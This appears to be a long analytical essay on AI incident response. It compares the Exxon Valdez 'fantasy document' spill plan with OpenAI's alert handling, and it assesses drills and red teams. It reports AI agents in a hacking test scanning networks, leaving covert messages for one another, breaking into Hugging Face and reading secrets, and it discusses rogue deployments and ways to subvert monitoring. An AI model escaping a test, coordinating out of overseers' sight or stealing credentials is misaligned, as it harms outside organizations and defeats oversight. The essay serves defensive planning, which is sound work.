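A response plan sets out what triggers a response, who acts, and what authority and tools they have. It works if people do something in the emergency that they would not have done without it. A notional plan only satisfies whoever asked for it. The two are hard to tell apart by reading them, so it helps to look first at a plan that was tested in a real emergency.

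### The oil spill plan for Prince William Sound

In 1989 the sociologist Lee Clarke went to Alaska to study the response to the Exxon Valdez oil spill. The public library in Valdez, the port where the Alaska pipeline ends, had a plan for a nuclear attack on the town but none for a large oil spill. In *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*, Clarke recalls telling a former oil worker that the industry's plans "read like fantasy documents". He later built his book *Mission Improbable* (1999) around the phrase. A fantasy document promises more than anyone can deliver and ignores what experts already know, so it can't guide people in an emergency.

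According to Guillén's (2001) review of the book, Clarke argues that organizations write such plans because they have to reassure regulators, courts, neighbors and the press, and a plan makes an unknown danger sound like an acceptable risk. For example, the US Postal Service had a plan for nuclear war that specified who would replace anyone who died, and members of Congress asked who would be left to write letters.

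The emergency physician Erik Auf der Heide described a related problem in 1989 as the "paper plan syndrome". People feel prepared because they have written a plan, whether or not anyone has the training or equipment to carry it out. Clarke is mostly concerned with plans that reassure outsiders rather than the planners themselves.

The most important plan in Prince William Sound belonged to Alyeska, a company that represented the pipeline's seven owners and had accepted responsibility for the first response to any spill there. The plan ran to 248 pages, perhaps two-thirds of them maps and equipment lists. According to Clarke, in *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill*, Alyeska included a very large spill only because state regulators insisted. Alyeska covered such a spill in about two pages and called it "highly unlikely".

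| | Alyeska's scenario for a large spill | The Exxon Valdez spill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size | 200,000 barrels | About 260,000 barrels |
| Weather | Winds of 5 knots, good visibility | Calm for two days, then winds of 70 miles per hour |
| Equipment | Booms (floating barriers) and skimmers at the ship within 5 hours | No boom around the ship for at least 35 hours |
| Coordination | Every agency informed and in agreement | Nobody willing to make important decisions |
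| Oil recovered | 65% | Under 20%, going by Clarke's later statement that no open-water response had ever reached that figure |

The tanker ran aground shortly after midnight on 24 March 1989. A state official who had boarded the ship phoned and woke Alyeska's president, who allegedly found the news hard to believe and went back to sleep. The only barge that could carry boom to the ship was due for replacement, so workers had unloaded its 7,000 feet of boom, and reloading it took ten hours.

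Clarke thinks the plan itself was at fault, though many people in Alaska thought the strategy was sound and the organizations had carried it out badly. One official told Clarke it was as if an airline pilot who had lost an engine had radioed the chief executive for instructions. But a proper response would have needed nearly 500,000 gallons of dispersant, a chemical that breaks up oil, and only 4,000 gallons were on hand. With less than 1% of the dispersant it needed, the plan could not have been saved by faster decisions, although they might have reduced the damage.

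To produce the recovery figures, the planners took assumptions from small spills in sheltered water, where cleanup can succeed, and applied them with little change to a huge spill at sea. Alaska's environmental regulator approved the plan anyway.

Clarke's *Mission Improbable* rests on about a dozen cases of fantasy planning, so it can show that a useless plan may satisfy everybody but not how often this happens. Guillén complains that Clarke wavers on whether such plans do nothing or make things worse. Guillén suspects they make things worse, because people who believe in a plan become less watchful and put less effort into prevention. This is plausible but not well supported. Realistic planning can still help, and the book describes several disasters in which it reduced the damage.

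### Five tests of a plan

The failures in Alaska suggest five things to look for in a response plan.

1. An observable trigger. Staff can tell from what they see that the response has to start, whether or not they find the news believable.
2. A named person on duty. Somebody identifiable will answer at any hour. BP's plan for spills in the Gulf of Mexico, current when the Deepwater Horizon well blew out in 2010, listed as an emergency responder a marine biologist who had been dead for years.
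3. Authority. That person can take the first costly step without finding someone more senior.
4. A tool that exists. The equipment is in place, works, and is large enough for the job.
5. Proof of use. Somebody has carried out the step with that tool, in an emergency or in a drill that resembled one.

A plan needs all five. If each held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold at once only about 60% of the time.

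The tests measure whether people can carry out a plan, not whether the plan is right. They also don't require planners to foresee the exact emergency, which is often impossible. Clarke quotes the political scientist Scott Sagan as saying that "things that have never happened before happen all the time". Although a developer could not have predicted a message board on a package server, it could have decided beforehand to stop any agents found on a network they had no permission to use, and to study them afterwards.

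### What OpenAI is adding to its plan

OpenAI has disclosed little about what its plan contained in June. The company now promises to identify "with more specificity" which teams must join the response to a misbehaving model, and to clarify decision rights, meaning who may order a step such as halting a training run. The old plan was probably unclear on both points, since OpenAI would otherwise have little need to make these promises.

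The responders treated the hacked server as an ordinary security breach. Clarke found the same habit at electric utilities, which based their plans for nuclear accidents on plans that had worked for storms and floods.

The new arrangements have two parts. The first concerns the monitors that read models' written reasoning and check their actions. When a monitor finds something worrying, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page someone at any hour, who may end the experiment. If the teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a system that would stop a test automatically if nobody answered the page.

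The second part is a protocol for misaligned behavior, which OpenAI is adding to the existing plan. It will sort behavior by severity and set a response for each level. The triggers will include attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorized coordination between agents, and getting past another company's security controls. The protocol will also specify who may isolate systems, who arranges to notify affected companies, and who approves a restart.

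The pause rule is the best idea in the package. It would require staff to have a reason to let a test continue, whereas on 27 June they needed a reason to stop it. This suits unfamiliar events because staff could pause the test before they understood what was happening.

The rule could have made a large difference on 19 July. The alert that day came at 12:03, and OpenAI began stopping the test at 17:37. If notification had taken the full 30 minutes and the investigation another 30, a pause would have come at about 13:03, before the agents read OpenAI's 956 stored secrets at 14:43. This assumes the responders could have found the right test within the hour, but in July they first had to trace the activity to ExploitGym, and the company-wide tool for finding and halting tests was still under development in late August.

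### Running the June alert through the new rules

The 27 June alert is a harder test, because OpenAI's staff investigated it promptly and still let the agents carry on. The new rules would probably have improved the outcome, but they could have failed in several ways.

The alert came from a network security tool that had detected scanning. OpenAI describes the 30-minute pause rule as part of its monitoring of models' reasoning, so it is unclear whether the rule would cover an alert from another system. The severity levels are meant to cover security signals too, but OpenAI was still working on them when it published its report. A reasoning monitor might well have raised its own alert, since OpenAI now runs such monitors on tests of this kind.

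Scanning inside a research network might also have ranked too low to page anyone. That matters less because the responders soon learned that the agents were leaving one another messages and using the server to reach other parts of the network, and both are on OpenAI's list of triggers. If the protocol had been in force, the responders would have had to pass the matter on to people who knew more about misaligned models, which is probably how the protocol would have helped most.

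The most worrying gap is in the phrase "false positive". In June, the responders confirmed that the alert was real, traced it to an authorized test, and judged that the test could go on. In ordinary security work, tracing suspicious activity to an authorized test is a good reason to close an alert. If OpenAI's staff apply that habit to the new rule, they can follow the rule exactly and still make the same decision again. The protocol should state that knowing where an alert came from does not clear it.

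Frequent false alarms would make the rule harder to follow. Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 runs a day and wrongly pages someone about one in every thousand. The team would get ten false alarms a day, each requiring up to half an hour of urgent work and perhaps causing a needless pause. Any team would then be tempted to clear alerts quickly or raise the threshold for a page. These numbers are hypothetical, and OpenAI has not published how often its monitors are wrong.

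The protocol's last weak point is how it handles restarts. OpenAI says the protocol will establish who approves a restart but not what that person must know first. A pause on 27 June would have achieved little if staff had then closed one hole in the server and resumed two days later, as they did in July.

| Test | Alyeska, March 1989 | OpenAI, 27 June 2026 | OpenAI's new rules, August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
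| Observable trigger | Failed: the president could disbelieve a phone call | Partly met: an alert, but no pause followed from it | Better, though the severity levels were unfinished |
| Person on duty | Failed | Met: staff investigated on a Saturday | Met on paper: paging at any hour |
| Authority | Failed: nobody would decide | Unclear | Better: the person paged may end the experiment |
| Tool that exists | Failed: boom unloaded, almost no dispersant | Partly met: no tool for halting tests across the company | Under development |
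| Proof of use | None | None published | None published |

Even in June, OpenAI's plan was much better than Alyeska's because it had people on duty and working alarms. Its new rules are also more specific than most that developers have published. But several were still promises in August, and OpenAI has yet to show that an alert in the middle of the night leads to a pause, though it could test this by practicing.

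### What other developers have published

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published a frontier safety policy by December 2025, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. These policies mostly deal with capability thresholds. A company tests whether a model could, for example, help someone build a weapon, and adds safeguards if it could. The company usually has days or weeks to react to such a test result, whereas an incident starts with something a model has already done.

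*All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) describes who would handle the response under that year's policies. When a Google DeepMind model reached an alert threshold, one or more of the company's safety and compliance councils would review and approve the response plan. Anthropic would take high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who help choose the board. Such bodies are a sensible check on a decision to release a model, but they can't replace a person on call, and in a fast emergency, approving a plan after the trigger will delay the response.

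Under Meta's simpler policy of February 2025, the company would stop developing a model that reached its "critical" level of risk. xAI's policy that August came closer to an incident plan. The company said it would cut off the accounts involved in a dangerous event, and would temporarily shut a system down completely if leaving it running made a catastrophe materially more likely. The shutdown is a clear action, but the decision to take it depends on a judgment about probabilities, which a responder cannot observe directly.

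Some of these commitments have since weakened. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported in July that outside reviewers thought Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had watered down or dropped earlier pledges to pause development. Dropping a pledge leaves a company with one fewer action that it has agreed on in advance, though the company could fairly reply that a promise it would never keep is a fantasy document and that dropping it is more honest.

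The reviewers worked on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies in six areas of safety. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI failed. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. These grades cover far more than response plans, so they are a poor guide to how a company would handle an emergency. The institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly for the breadth of its testing. Axios published its story on 7 July, four days before the break-in began.

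Closer studies of the documents are also discouraging. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve developers' policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in AI and other dangerous industries. It found the policies too vague for outsiders to judge whether the planned responses would be adequate. In August 2026, Guidelight AI Standards reportedly gave developers' containment plans an average score of 1.2 out of 5.

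All these grades depend on what companies make public, and a company may have a good plan that it keeps private. It has a legitimate reason to do so, since an attacker or a model could exploit a detailed account of its alarms and shutdown procedures. A low grade therefore shows mainly that outsiders have no basis for confidence. Publishing the full text would only partly solve this, since Alaska's regulators had Alyeska's whole plan and still approved it. Outsiders would learn more from evidence that people had used the plan successfully, and a company could share that evidence without revealing much that would help an attacker.

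### Reporting laws, and plans that involve other companies

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. This is more than most places require. But Alaska also required a plan for a large oil spill, and the plan it got was two pages long and assumed good weather. A company that faces penalties for breaking its own framework may also prefer to write one so general that it is hard to break.

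The reporting deadlines are more precise. California usually allows 15 days and New York allows 72 hours. The EU's code of practice, as published in July 2025, gives developers who sign it between two and 15 days, depending on the harm, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

None of these deadlines would have made OpenAI act sooner in July. They run from the time a developer learns of the incident or of its model's part in it, which for OpenAI was 20 July. The 72 hours allowed by New York's law, which was not in force, would have ended on 23 July, the EU's five days on 25 July and California's 15 days on 4 August. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. The long delay came before the discovery, when no deadline had started to run.

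The laws may not have applied anyway. A California official said the break-in did not meet the state's threshold. Europe's reporting rules may not cover the internal prototype that carried out most of the break-in, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI's announcement may therefore have gone beyond its legal duties, which is to its credit, but it also means the public learned of the incident partly because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

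Even a perfect reporting law would do little for a company under attack, because the reports go to governments. Developers' own policies don't solve this problem. They lack the consistent approach to escalation that Somani and colleagues looked for, and they concentrate on preventing harm within one company, whereas the July break-in involved two.

More plans would not necessarily help. At least five plans covered Prince William Sound in 1989, from the national plan down to Alyeska's, and Clarke lists "over-organization" as one of the obstacles to foresight there. In Alyeska's scenarios, every agency understood its role and acted at the right moment, which Clarke compares to a computer model.

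Something as small as a staffed contact point at each large developer might have been enough in July. Hugging Face knew by 16 July that its attacker was a system of AI agents, but it did not know whose. With a contact for such cases at each developer, it could have sent all of them the same question and the technical traces it had found, and a direct question is harder to overlook than a blog post. OpenAI might have recognized the name of its own package server, if Hugging Face had found it by then. Anthropic might have begun its search for similar cases on 16 July instead of 23 July.

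Such a channel would have to pass the same five tests as any other plan, and authority would probably be the hardest. An employee who answers "yes, those agents are ours" may be admitting legal liability for the developer. Unless the developer has decided beforehand that the person on duty may give that answer, the question will go to the lawyers while the agents are still running.

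## Drills: what they test and what they miss

A developer can use drills to test its response plan before an emergency, but drills vary a great deal in how much they show about whether the plan works.

Participants in a tabletop exercise talk through a scenario without touching real systems. In a live exercise, the people who would respond to a real incident carry out the response on real systems. Organizers can announce a live exercise in advance or run it without warning.

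| Drill | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tabletop | Disagreement about who decides, gaps in the plan, missing contacts | Whether anyone would notice the event, or whether the tools work |
| Announced live exercise | Broken tools, missing permissions, how long a known step takes | Who answers at a bad moment, or whether they recognize what they see |
| Unannounced live exercise | Whether the people on duty notice, believe and act on a warning | How they behave when the harm is real, or when events go beyond what the designers imagined |

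The alert of 27 June shows why the differences matter. Nobody put the question to OpenAI's on-call staff the way a facilitator would in a tabletop exercise, by describing agents leaving one another notes on a server and asking whether to stop the test. Most people in the exercise would probably say yes, because they could tell from the question that the notes were important.

An announced live exercise would probably have shown OpenAI that it had no tool for stopping tests across the company. But people fix problems before an announced exercise, so it can miss lapses in everyday readiness. When the Exxon Valdez spill happened, Alyeska's response barge did not have its boom on board. If Alyeska had known the date in advance, somebody would have loaded the boom. Only a surprise exercise could have tested the judgment that failed at OpenAI in June.

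### The government tabletops of 2024

The best-documented drills for AI incidents are tabletop exercises that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran with industry. The first took place in June 2024 at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. According to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, more than 50 experts from companies, the US government and foreign governments spent four hours on a simulated cyberattack involving an AI system. The companies included Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and Palantir.

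If 50 people share four hours equally, each has less than five minutes to speak, so nobody can have practiced much. The exercise was mainly useful for making contacts. Clayton Romans, a CISA official, told Axios that it helped the agency work out whom to call at each company, and helped the companies work out whom to call in government. Hugging Face could have used a list of contacts at AI developers in July 2026.

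A second tabletop tested a draft playbook for sharing information about AI security incidents, this time with infrastructure companies that use AI. CISA published the finished playbook in January 2025. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists aims that include examining how companies respond to a "multistage AI incident" and finding weaknesses in their plans. The aims do not include measuring how quickly participants detect or stop an incident, which a tabletop cannot do. The exercises also concentrated on cyber incidents involving AI systems, a more familiar problem than a developer discovering that an intrusion came from its own test.

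### What developers have promised

OpenAI once planned to hold drills every year. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, gave the job of calling for them to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel that advises the company's leaders on severe risks. The drills were meant to build "muscle memory" for fast-moving emergencies and to help the company find default responses that could withstand "the pressures of our business or our culture". The second purpose now looks farsighted, because executives reportedly answered employees' warnings by pointing to the release schedule.

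Sixteen months later, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) listed "Deprioritize safety drills" among its changes, because OpenAI was moving to what it considered a more durable approach of continuously red-teaming its safeguards and assessing how well they work. There seems to be no public record of any drill under the earlier promise.

The change had some merit. Bombing skills practiced at the Navy's school in Fallon faded within weeks, so one drill a year would not have built much lasting skill, and continuous testing can cover many more cases. But testing a safeguard doesn't show what people do after it works. On 27 June the monitoring tool worked, and the responders even traced the alert correctly.

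The 2025 framework does describe a better test. Its examples of how to check human oversight include studies of whether people "reliably understand and act on monitor flags before significant harm occurred", which is what a good drill would measure. However, the framework does not commit OpenAI to running such studies.

The drills do not reappear in later documents. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) released on 28 May to explain how it complies with new laws, describes the AI Safety Incident Response Plan without mentioning exercises. Under the framework, the company "may" hold a retrospective after an incident "if needed", so even the review is optional. The changes OpenAI announced in August, after the break-in, do not include drills for responders either. According to its technical report, the company is adding automated probes that will regularly test whether its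 controls are working. These should help, but they do not test how people respond to an alert.

In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic also promised to write procedures for several kinds of emergency and run exercises to make sure it was ready. Its examples were pausing training when a model reached a dangerous level of capability, a security breach involving model weights, and a severe jailbreak, which is a way of getting around a released model's safeguards. They did not include a model breaking out of a test. The third version of the policy weakened the commitment to pause, according to the reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), so Anthropic has less reason to rehearse a pause.

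The same index contains the most direct evidence about whether companies have held drills. In its survey, the institute asked each company whether it had held a full live "drill/simulation" of its emergency response within the previous year.

| Company | Answer about drills |
| --- | --- |
| Z.ai | Said it had held one |
| OpenAI | Described its plans and a real rollback, but named no drill |
| Anthropic | Pointed to its published policies, but named no drill |
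| Google DeepMind, Meta | Returned the survey, but gave no answer to this question |
| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI | Did not return the survey |

Z.ai's answer is weak evidence because the company ticked a box without giving a date, scenario or result, and the phrase "drill/simulation" could cover quite different events. Z.ai also ticked the box for being able to roll a model back to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours. But anyone can download its GLM-5.2 model, as Hugging Face did in July, and Z.ai can't roll back copies on other people's computers.

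OpenAI's example was the flattering ChatGPT update that it withdrew in 2025. A real rollback is better evidence than a drill, but this one took about 24 hours, twice the limit in the survey, and replacing a public chatbot is a different task from finding and stopping agents in an internal test. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) records nearly the same answers from OpenAI and Anthropic half a year earlier.

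The leading developers may still hold drills and keep them private, and the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before the break-in. A missing tick is also weak evidence by itself, because OpenAI left the boxes for rollbacks and response plans unticked but described both in words. OpenAI's failure to mention a drill in several paragraphs about its readiness is stronger evidence. No large American developer seems to have published the date, scenario and result of a live drill for an AI safety incident.

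### Whether exercises work

Hospitals and disaster agencies have held drills for decades, but the research on them is weaker than one might expect. Hsu and colleagues (2004) reviewed studies of training hospital staff for mass-casualty incidents and found only 21 that met their criteria, most of them about drills. The studies suggested that drills taught staff the procedures and exposed problems with command, communications and the movement of patients. But most of the studies had serious design weaknesses, and the reviewers called the evidence on effectiveness limited.

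Skryabina and colleagues (2017) reviewed the literature on health emergency exercises and found that participants tended to report knowing more and feeling more confident afterwards. They found much less evidence that the participants' organizations then did better in real emergencies.

Researchers probably measure confidence so often because it takes only a questionnaire after the drill. Performance in a real disaster is much harder to study, because disasters are rare and the hospitals they strike differ in many ways besides how often they drilled. But confidence is a poor measure of performance, as the American defeat at Kasserine showed.

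Even when a drill reveals the right problem, people may not fix it in time. In July 2004, officials in Louisiana worked through the effects of Hurricane Pam, an imaginary storm that flooded New Orleans. Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months later, when much of the follow-up planning was still unfinished.

The research therefore supports using drills to find faults, but it gives little reason to think that they make an organization good at emergencies. Finding faults may be reason enough for an AI developer to hold drills, because they can reveal with little effort the kind of faults that appeared in July, such as the missing tool for halting tests.

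### Google's tests on live systems

Technology companies already know how to run demanding drills. Google has held annual disaster-recovery tests, called DiRT, since the mid-2000s. Kripa Krishnan, who ran the program, explained in *Weathering the Unexpected* (2012) that Google deliberately breaks live systems over several days and bars some leaders and experts from helping, to see whether everyone else can manage. A tabletop exercise, by contrast, usually gathers the people who know the most.

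DiRT prepares staff for accidents, such as a disconnected data center, but not for an AI system that might look for another way to cause harm. Most of the evidence that it works comes from Google. Still, DiRT shows that a serious company will run live exercises on important systems despite the risk. Google DeepMind belongs to the same corporate group, so it would be a natural candidate to adopt the method.

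### A drill for an ambiguous Saturday alert

A developer might run a drill to find out whether its weekend staff would now stop a test like the one in June. Using a capable model with its safeguards off to play the agents would risk a second break-in, so the organizers have a person control a simple program in a sealed part of the research network. OpenAI's 2025 framework already suggests that testers could pretend to be an agent to check whether monitors catch them.

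An alert about scanning inside the network reaches the on-call responder through the normal system at 14:00 on a Saturday. By 14:20 the responder has traced it to an approved test of hacking ability, which is correct but incomplete. The drill's organizers have also planted a clue in another team's records, which show that somebody created an administrator account the day before. The responders in June seem to have missed a real clue of this kind.

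A responder who closes the alert at 14:25 because the test is authorized repeats the June decision. One who pauses the test by 14:30 follows OpenAI's new rule, even without finding the account. The best response would be to pause the test and call someone who studies misaligned models, who might think to look for the account.

| Design choice | Notional version | Realistic version |
| --- | --- | --- |
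| Timing | A weekday morning, on everyone's calendar | A weekend that only the organizers know |
| People | The best experts, already in the room | Whoever is on call, with the resident expert out of reach |
| First sign | A briefing that agents have escaped | An ordinary alert among other alerts |
| Innocent explanation | None | A true one that is incomplete |
| Opponent | Stops at the first obstacle | Tries another route when staff block one |
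| Tools | "We would now stop the run" | Staff stop a run with the tool they actually have |
| Ending | Somebody orders a pause | A manager with a deadline asks to restart |

The innocent explanation matters most, because without it the drill only tests whether people respond to an obvious emergency, which OpenAI's staff did reasonably well on 19 and 20 July. The restart request matters almost as much, because the decision that is hardest to excuse came after the repair in early July.

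The drill would also help show whether a bad decision comes from the plan or from how staff use it. Afterwards, the organizers can ask the responder what they consulted. A responder who never opened the plan needs practice, but if they opened it and found nothing that fitted, the company needs a better plan.

The CleanTechnica opinion column *The Real AI Safety Discussion That Just Isn't Happening* argues that AI companies should copy emergency managers, who drill for rare and dangerous events until the response is almost a reflex. This approach suits an incident like the one on 19 July, when agents were reading OpenAI's secrets within three hours of the alert. It suits 27 June less well, because staff had two weeks to act, and their reflex to close an alert traced to an approved test may have been part of the problem. The Saturday drill partly trains staff to distrust that reflex.

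One drill is weak evidence of how well a team will respond to a real incident. A team that makes the right decision half the time has a 50% chance of passing one drill but only about a 3% chance of passing five in a row, if the drills are independent. A team that fails one time in five still has about a 7% chance of passing twelve in a row. Some drills should contain no real problem, so that staff can't pass by pausing everything. In those, the organizers would measure how quickly the team cleared the alert and let the work continue.

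The details have to change from one drill to the next. Everyone on call at OpenAI has presumably read about the message board, so a drill that copied the June events would mostly test their memory of the report.

### Objections

The easiest objection to answer is that drills cost too much. Monthly drills that each took 40 hours to prepare and occupied four responders for three hours would use about 620 staff hours a year, roughly a third of one full-time job. These figures are guesses, and they leave out the cost of pausing tests. But OpenAI held back its largest planned training run for weeks after the break-in, and that delay must have cost far more.

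Disruption is a more serious worry, because safety tests can cause disasters. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986 during a test of whether a slowing turbine could keep the cooling pumps running, after operators had switched off safety systems. The Hugging Face break-in also began with a test meant to make models safer. This risk is a good reason to use a harmless program in a sealed network and to let one organizer end the drill at once, but a weaker reason to avoid surprising the staff, since a surprise drill doesn't have to involve anything dangerous.

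Frequent drills might also teach people to assume that a real alert is another exercise. When air traffic controllers reported a hijacking on 11 September 2001, the military's first reply included "Is this real-world or exercise?" A large exercise was under way that week, but the 9/11 Commission found that it had, if anything, sped up the response because more staff were on duty. Drills are also likely to cause much less fatigue than false alarms. A team that gets several false alarms a day will hardly notice one more alert a month, and the company may learn from the drill that its staff have stopped taking alerts seriously.

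Staff may resent surprise drills, especially if a failure could count against them. Managers can reduce this resentment, though probably not eliminate it, by telling everyone that surprise drills will happen, without saying when, and by recording what went wrong with the plan and the tools instead of grading individuals.

The objection to drills with the most evidence is that they can create false confidence. In 1941, umpires rated a task force from the 32nd Division very highly, but the division struggled badly at Buna a year later. A developer that passes its own drills may relax in the same way, or be tempted to design drills it can pass. The best protection is to judge the program by the faults it finds and how soon somebody fixes them. If a year of drills finds no faults, the drills were probably too easy.

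## Red teams: testing the model and testing the organization

A realistic drill needs an opponent, and a red team plays that role. AI developers already do a lot of red teaming, but most of it tests their models. A developer can be very good at testing models without learning how its staff would handle an incident.

### Three meanings of red teaming

In model red teaming, testers try to get a model to produce something harmful, such as instructions for making a weapon. The developer then retrains the model or adds a filter. In system red teaming, testers attack what surrounds the model, including the sandbox, the network and the monitoring software, and engineers fix the vulnerabilities the testers find. In response red teaming, testers create the signs of a real incident and watch whether people notice, understand what is happening and stop it. If they fail, the remedy may be a new rule,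 more practice or a different person on call.

Good performance by a model, a monitoring tool or a response team is little evidence that the other two will perform well. On 27 June OpenAI's monitoring tool detected the agents scanning the network, and the responders let the test continue. Better-behaved models might not have scanned the network, but testing the models' answers could not have shown how the responders would react.

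Guardrails that do well in model red teaming can even hinder incident response. Testers want them to refuse attack commands, but the same refusals kept commercial models from analyzing Hugging Face's attack log.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that outside testers have usually examined a finished model shortly before its release. The Hugging Face break-in happened much earlier in development. Apollo adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, including how it responds to worrying behavior. Apollo wants to do this kind of work inside AI companies, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the July events support its argument.

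Responders can learn from model testing what they may have to face. A team that knows a model is very good at hacking has more reason to worry when that model starts scanning a network. But it is a mistake to treat model testing as a substitute for testing the responders, as OpenAI came close to doing when it gave drills less priority in 2025.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

The best-known dispute over a red team concerns Millennium Challenge 2002, a three-week war game run by the US Joint Forces Command. *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) gives an account based on interviews with most of the senior officers involved. The game, set in 2007, cost $250 million and combined computer simulation with live maneuvers. A Blue team of 350 people played American forces, and a Red team of 90 played a hostile Gulf power that most people took to be Iran or Iraq. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general,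 commanded Red. General Buck Kernan, head of the Joint Forces Command, promised beforehand that Red had "the ability to win here".

Blue began with an eight-point ultimatum that ended in a demand for surrender. Van Riper concluded that Blue would attack no matter what Red did, so he struck first, as soon as the American carrier group came within range. Red fired missiles from land, merchant ships and low-flying aircraft, and sent in speedboats packed with explosives. The attack overwhelmed the fleet's defenses and sank 19 ships, including the carrier, in at most ten minutes.

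Kernan had real troops waiting to practice a landing, so he told the game's controllers to refloat the fleet. They then forbade Red to fire on Blue's transport aircraft, ordered it to put its air defenses out in the open, and refused its request to use chemical weapons. Van Riper later found that Red's chief of staff was taking orders from the controllers, and gave up command six days into the game.

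Van Riper wrote in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002) that the controllers ruled the first strike had destroyed only four ships, none of them a major warship. According to Van Riper, they reached that number by working out the fewest ships Blue needed to carry on. Later, when Blue could not gather enough force to attack four defended islands, the controllers had Red script a surrender on two of them.

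### A rigged test, or a sensible use of an expensive exercise

Van Riper called the game "a sham intended to prove what they wanted to prove". Gary Anderson, who served on the Red team, and Dave Dilegge, who served on another red team supporting the game, largely agree. In War on the Rocks' *Six Rules for Wargaming*, they write that the controllers restored the fleet several times, each time taking away some of Red's capabilities, until Blue could hold its own. The people whose ideas the game was testing also oversaw both teams and the controllers. The Joint Forces Command's final report, which became public in 2010, acknowledged that limits on Red had grown until "the end state was scripted".

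Kernan defended the exercise by arguing that Van Riper had mistaken an experiment for a contest. In a press briefing, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), he explained that Blue would have waited for chemical contamination to clear in a real war, but could not in the game because the large transport planes were available for only 36 hours. General Peter Pace, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also denied that anyone had rigged the game. In any exercise, he said, "somebody has to be the object of the other person's experiment" (Taipei Times, 2002).

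Kernan also thought the simulation had made Red's first strike look more effective than it was. The live ships had to stay in training lanes near the coast, so the software moved the simulated fleet there too, much closer to shore than the Navy would normally fight. Staff had also switched off some of the ships' automatic defenses because they kept firing at civilian traffic in the simulation. These complaints are reasonable, but Van Riper reports that a retired naval officer, after learning of a flaw in how the software handled air-launched missiles, removed every hit by them and found that Blue would have lost only one ship fewer. That check did not correct for the fleet's position, so the size of Red's victory is uncertain, but Blue had plainly not expected the attack.

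Refloating the fleet is easy to defend, since stopping after ten minutes would have wasted most of what the exercise could teach. But Red grew weaker after each reset, which is much harder to defend. Nobody can tell whether Blue did better because it had learned or because it faced less opposition. Officials nevertheless announced that the game had validated every major concept. Kernan was more careful at the briefing, saying that only two of the four main concepts were ready to go forward.

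Blue's commander, B. B. Bell, called the defeat a disaster "from which we all learned a great lesson" and, by Bell's estimate, went on to set up at least 20 red teams. A game that the defenders can't lose may still train them, but it isn't evidence that they would win.

An AI developer does the equivalent of refloating the fleet when it fixes the weakness a red team exploited and then tests again. This is sensible if the red team faces no new restrictions, but if the developer also forbids the other methods that worked, the second result means very little.

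### METR's tester at Anthropic

METR carried out the best-known AI exercise of this kind. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the danger from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they monitored them. METR wanted to know whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission.

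METR concluded that in February and March 2026 agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months.

Part of the evidence came from a separate exercise that an Anthropic employee had proposed. A METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic playing a hostile model to test whether such a model could get past the company's defenses, and found several new weaknesses. But METR describes the target as "a subset" of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems. This was system red teaming, so it did not measure how soon Anthropic's staff would have noticed a hostile agent or what they would have done next.

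When METR published its report in May, nobody at Anthropic knew that Claude models had broken into outside organizations in January and April. Those intrusions happened during hacking tests in an outside supplier's environment, which METR's exercise probably didn't cover. The exercise could therefore have been sound and still missed them.

METR acknowledges limits on its independence. Any company could have left the wider study without public disclosure, and companies could remove private information about themselves. METR also omitted some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and did not consider very relevant. The finding that small rogue deployments were plausible is more credible because it was published despite these limits, but the absence of harsher findings is not very reassuring.

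A similar exercise at OpenAI began on 21 July, the day the company admitted its part in the break-in. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes three weeks of work by two testers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research. They estimated how much of the agents' activity OpenAI monitored, and whether agents could in principle disable or subvert the monitoring. They read internal code and interviewed about a dozen staff. Such access helps testers find many flaws quickly, but an exercise that staff know about can't show whether they would notice an unannounced attack. The exercise also covered only the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, not the changes OpenAI was then making.

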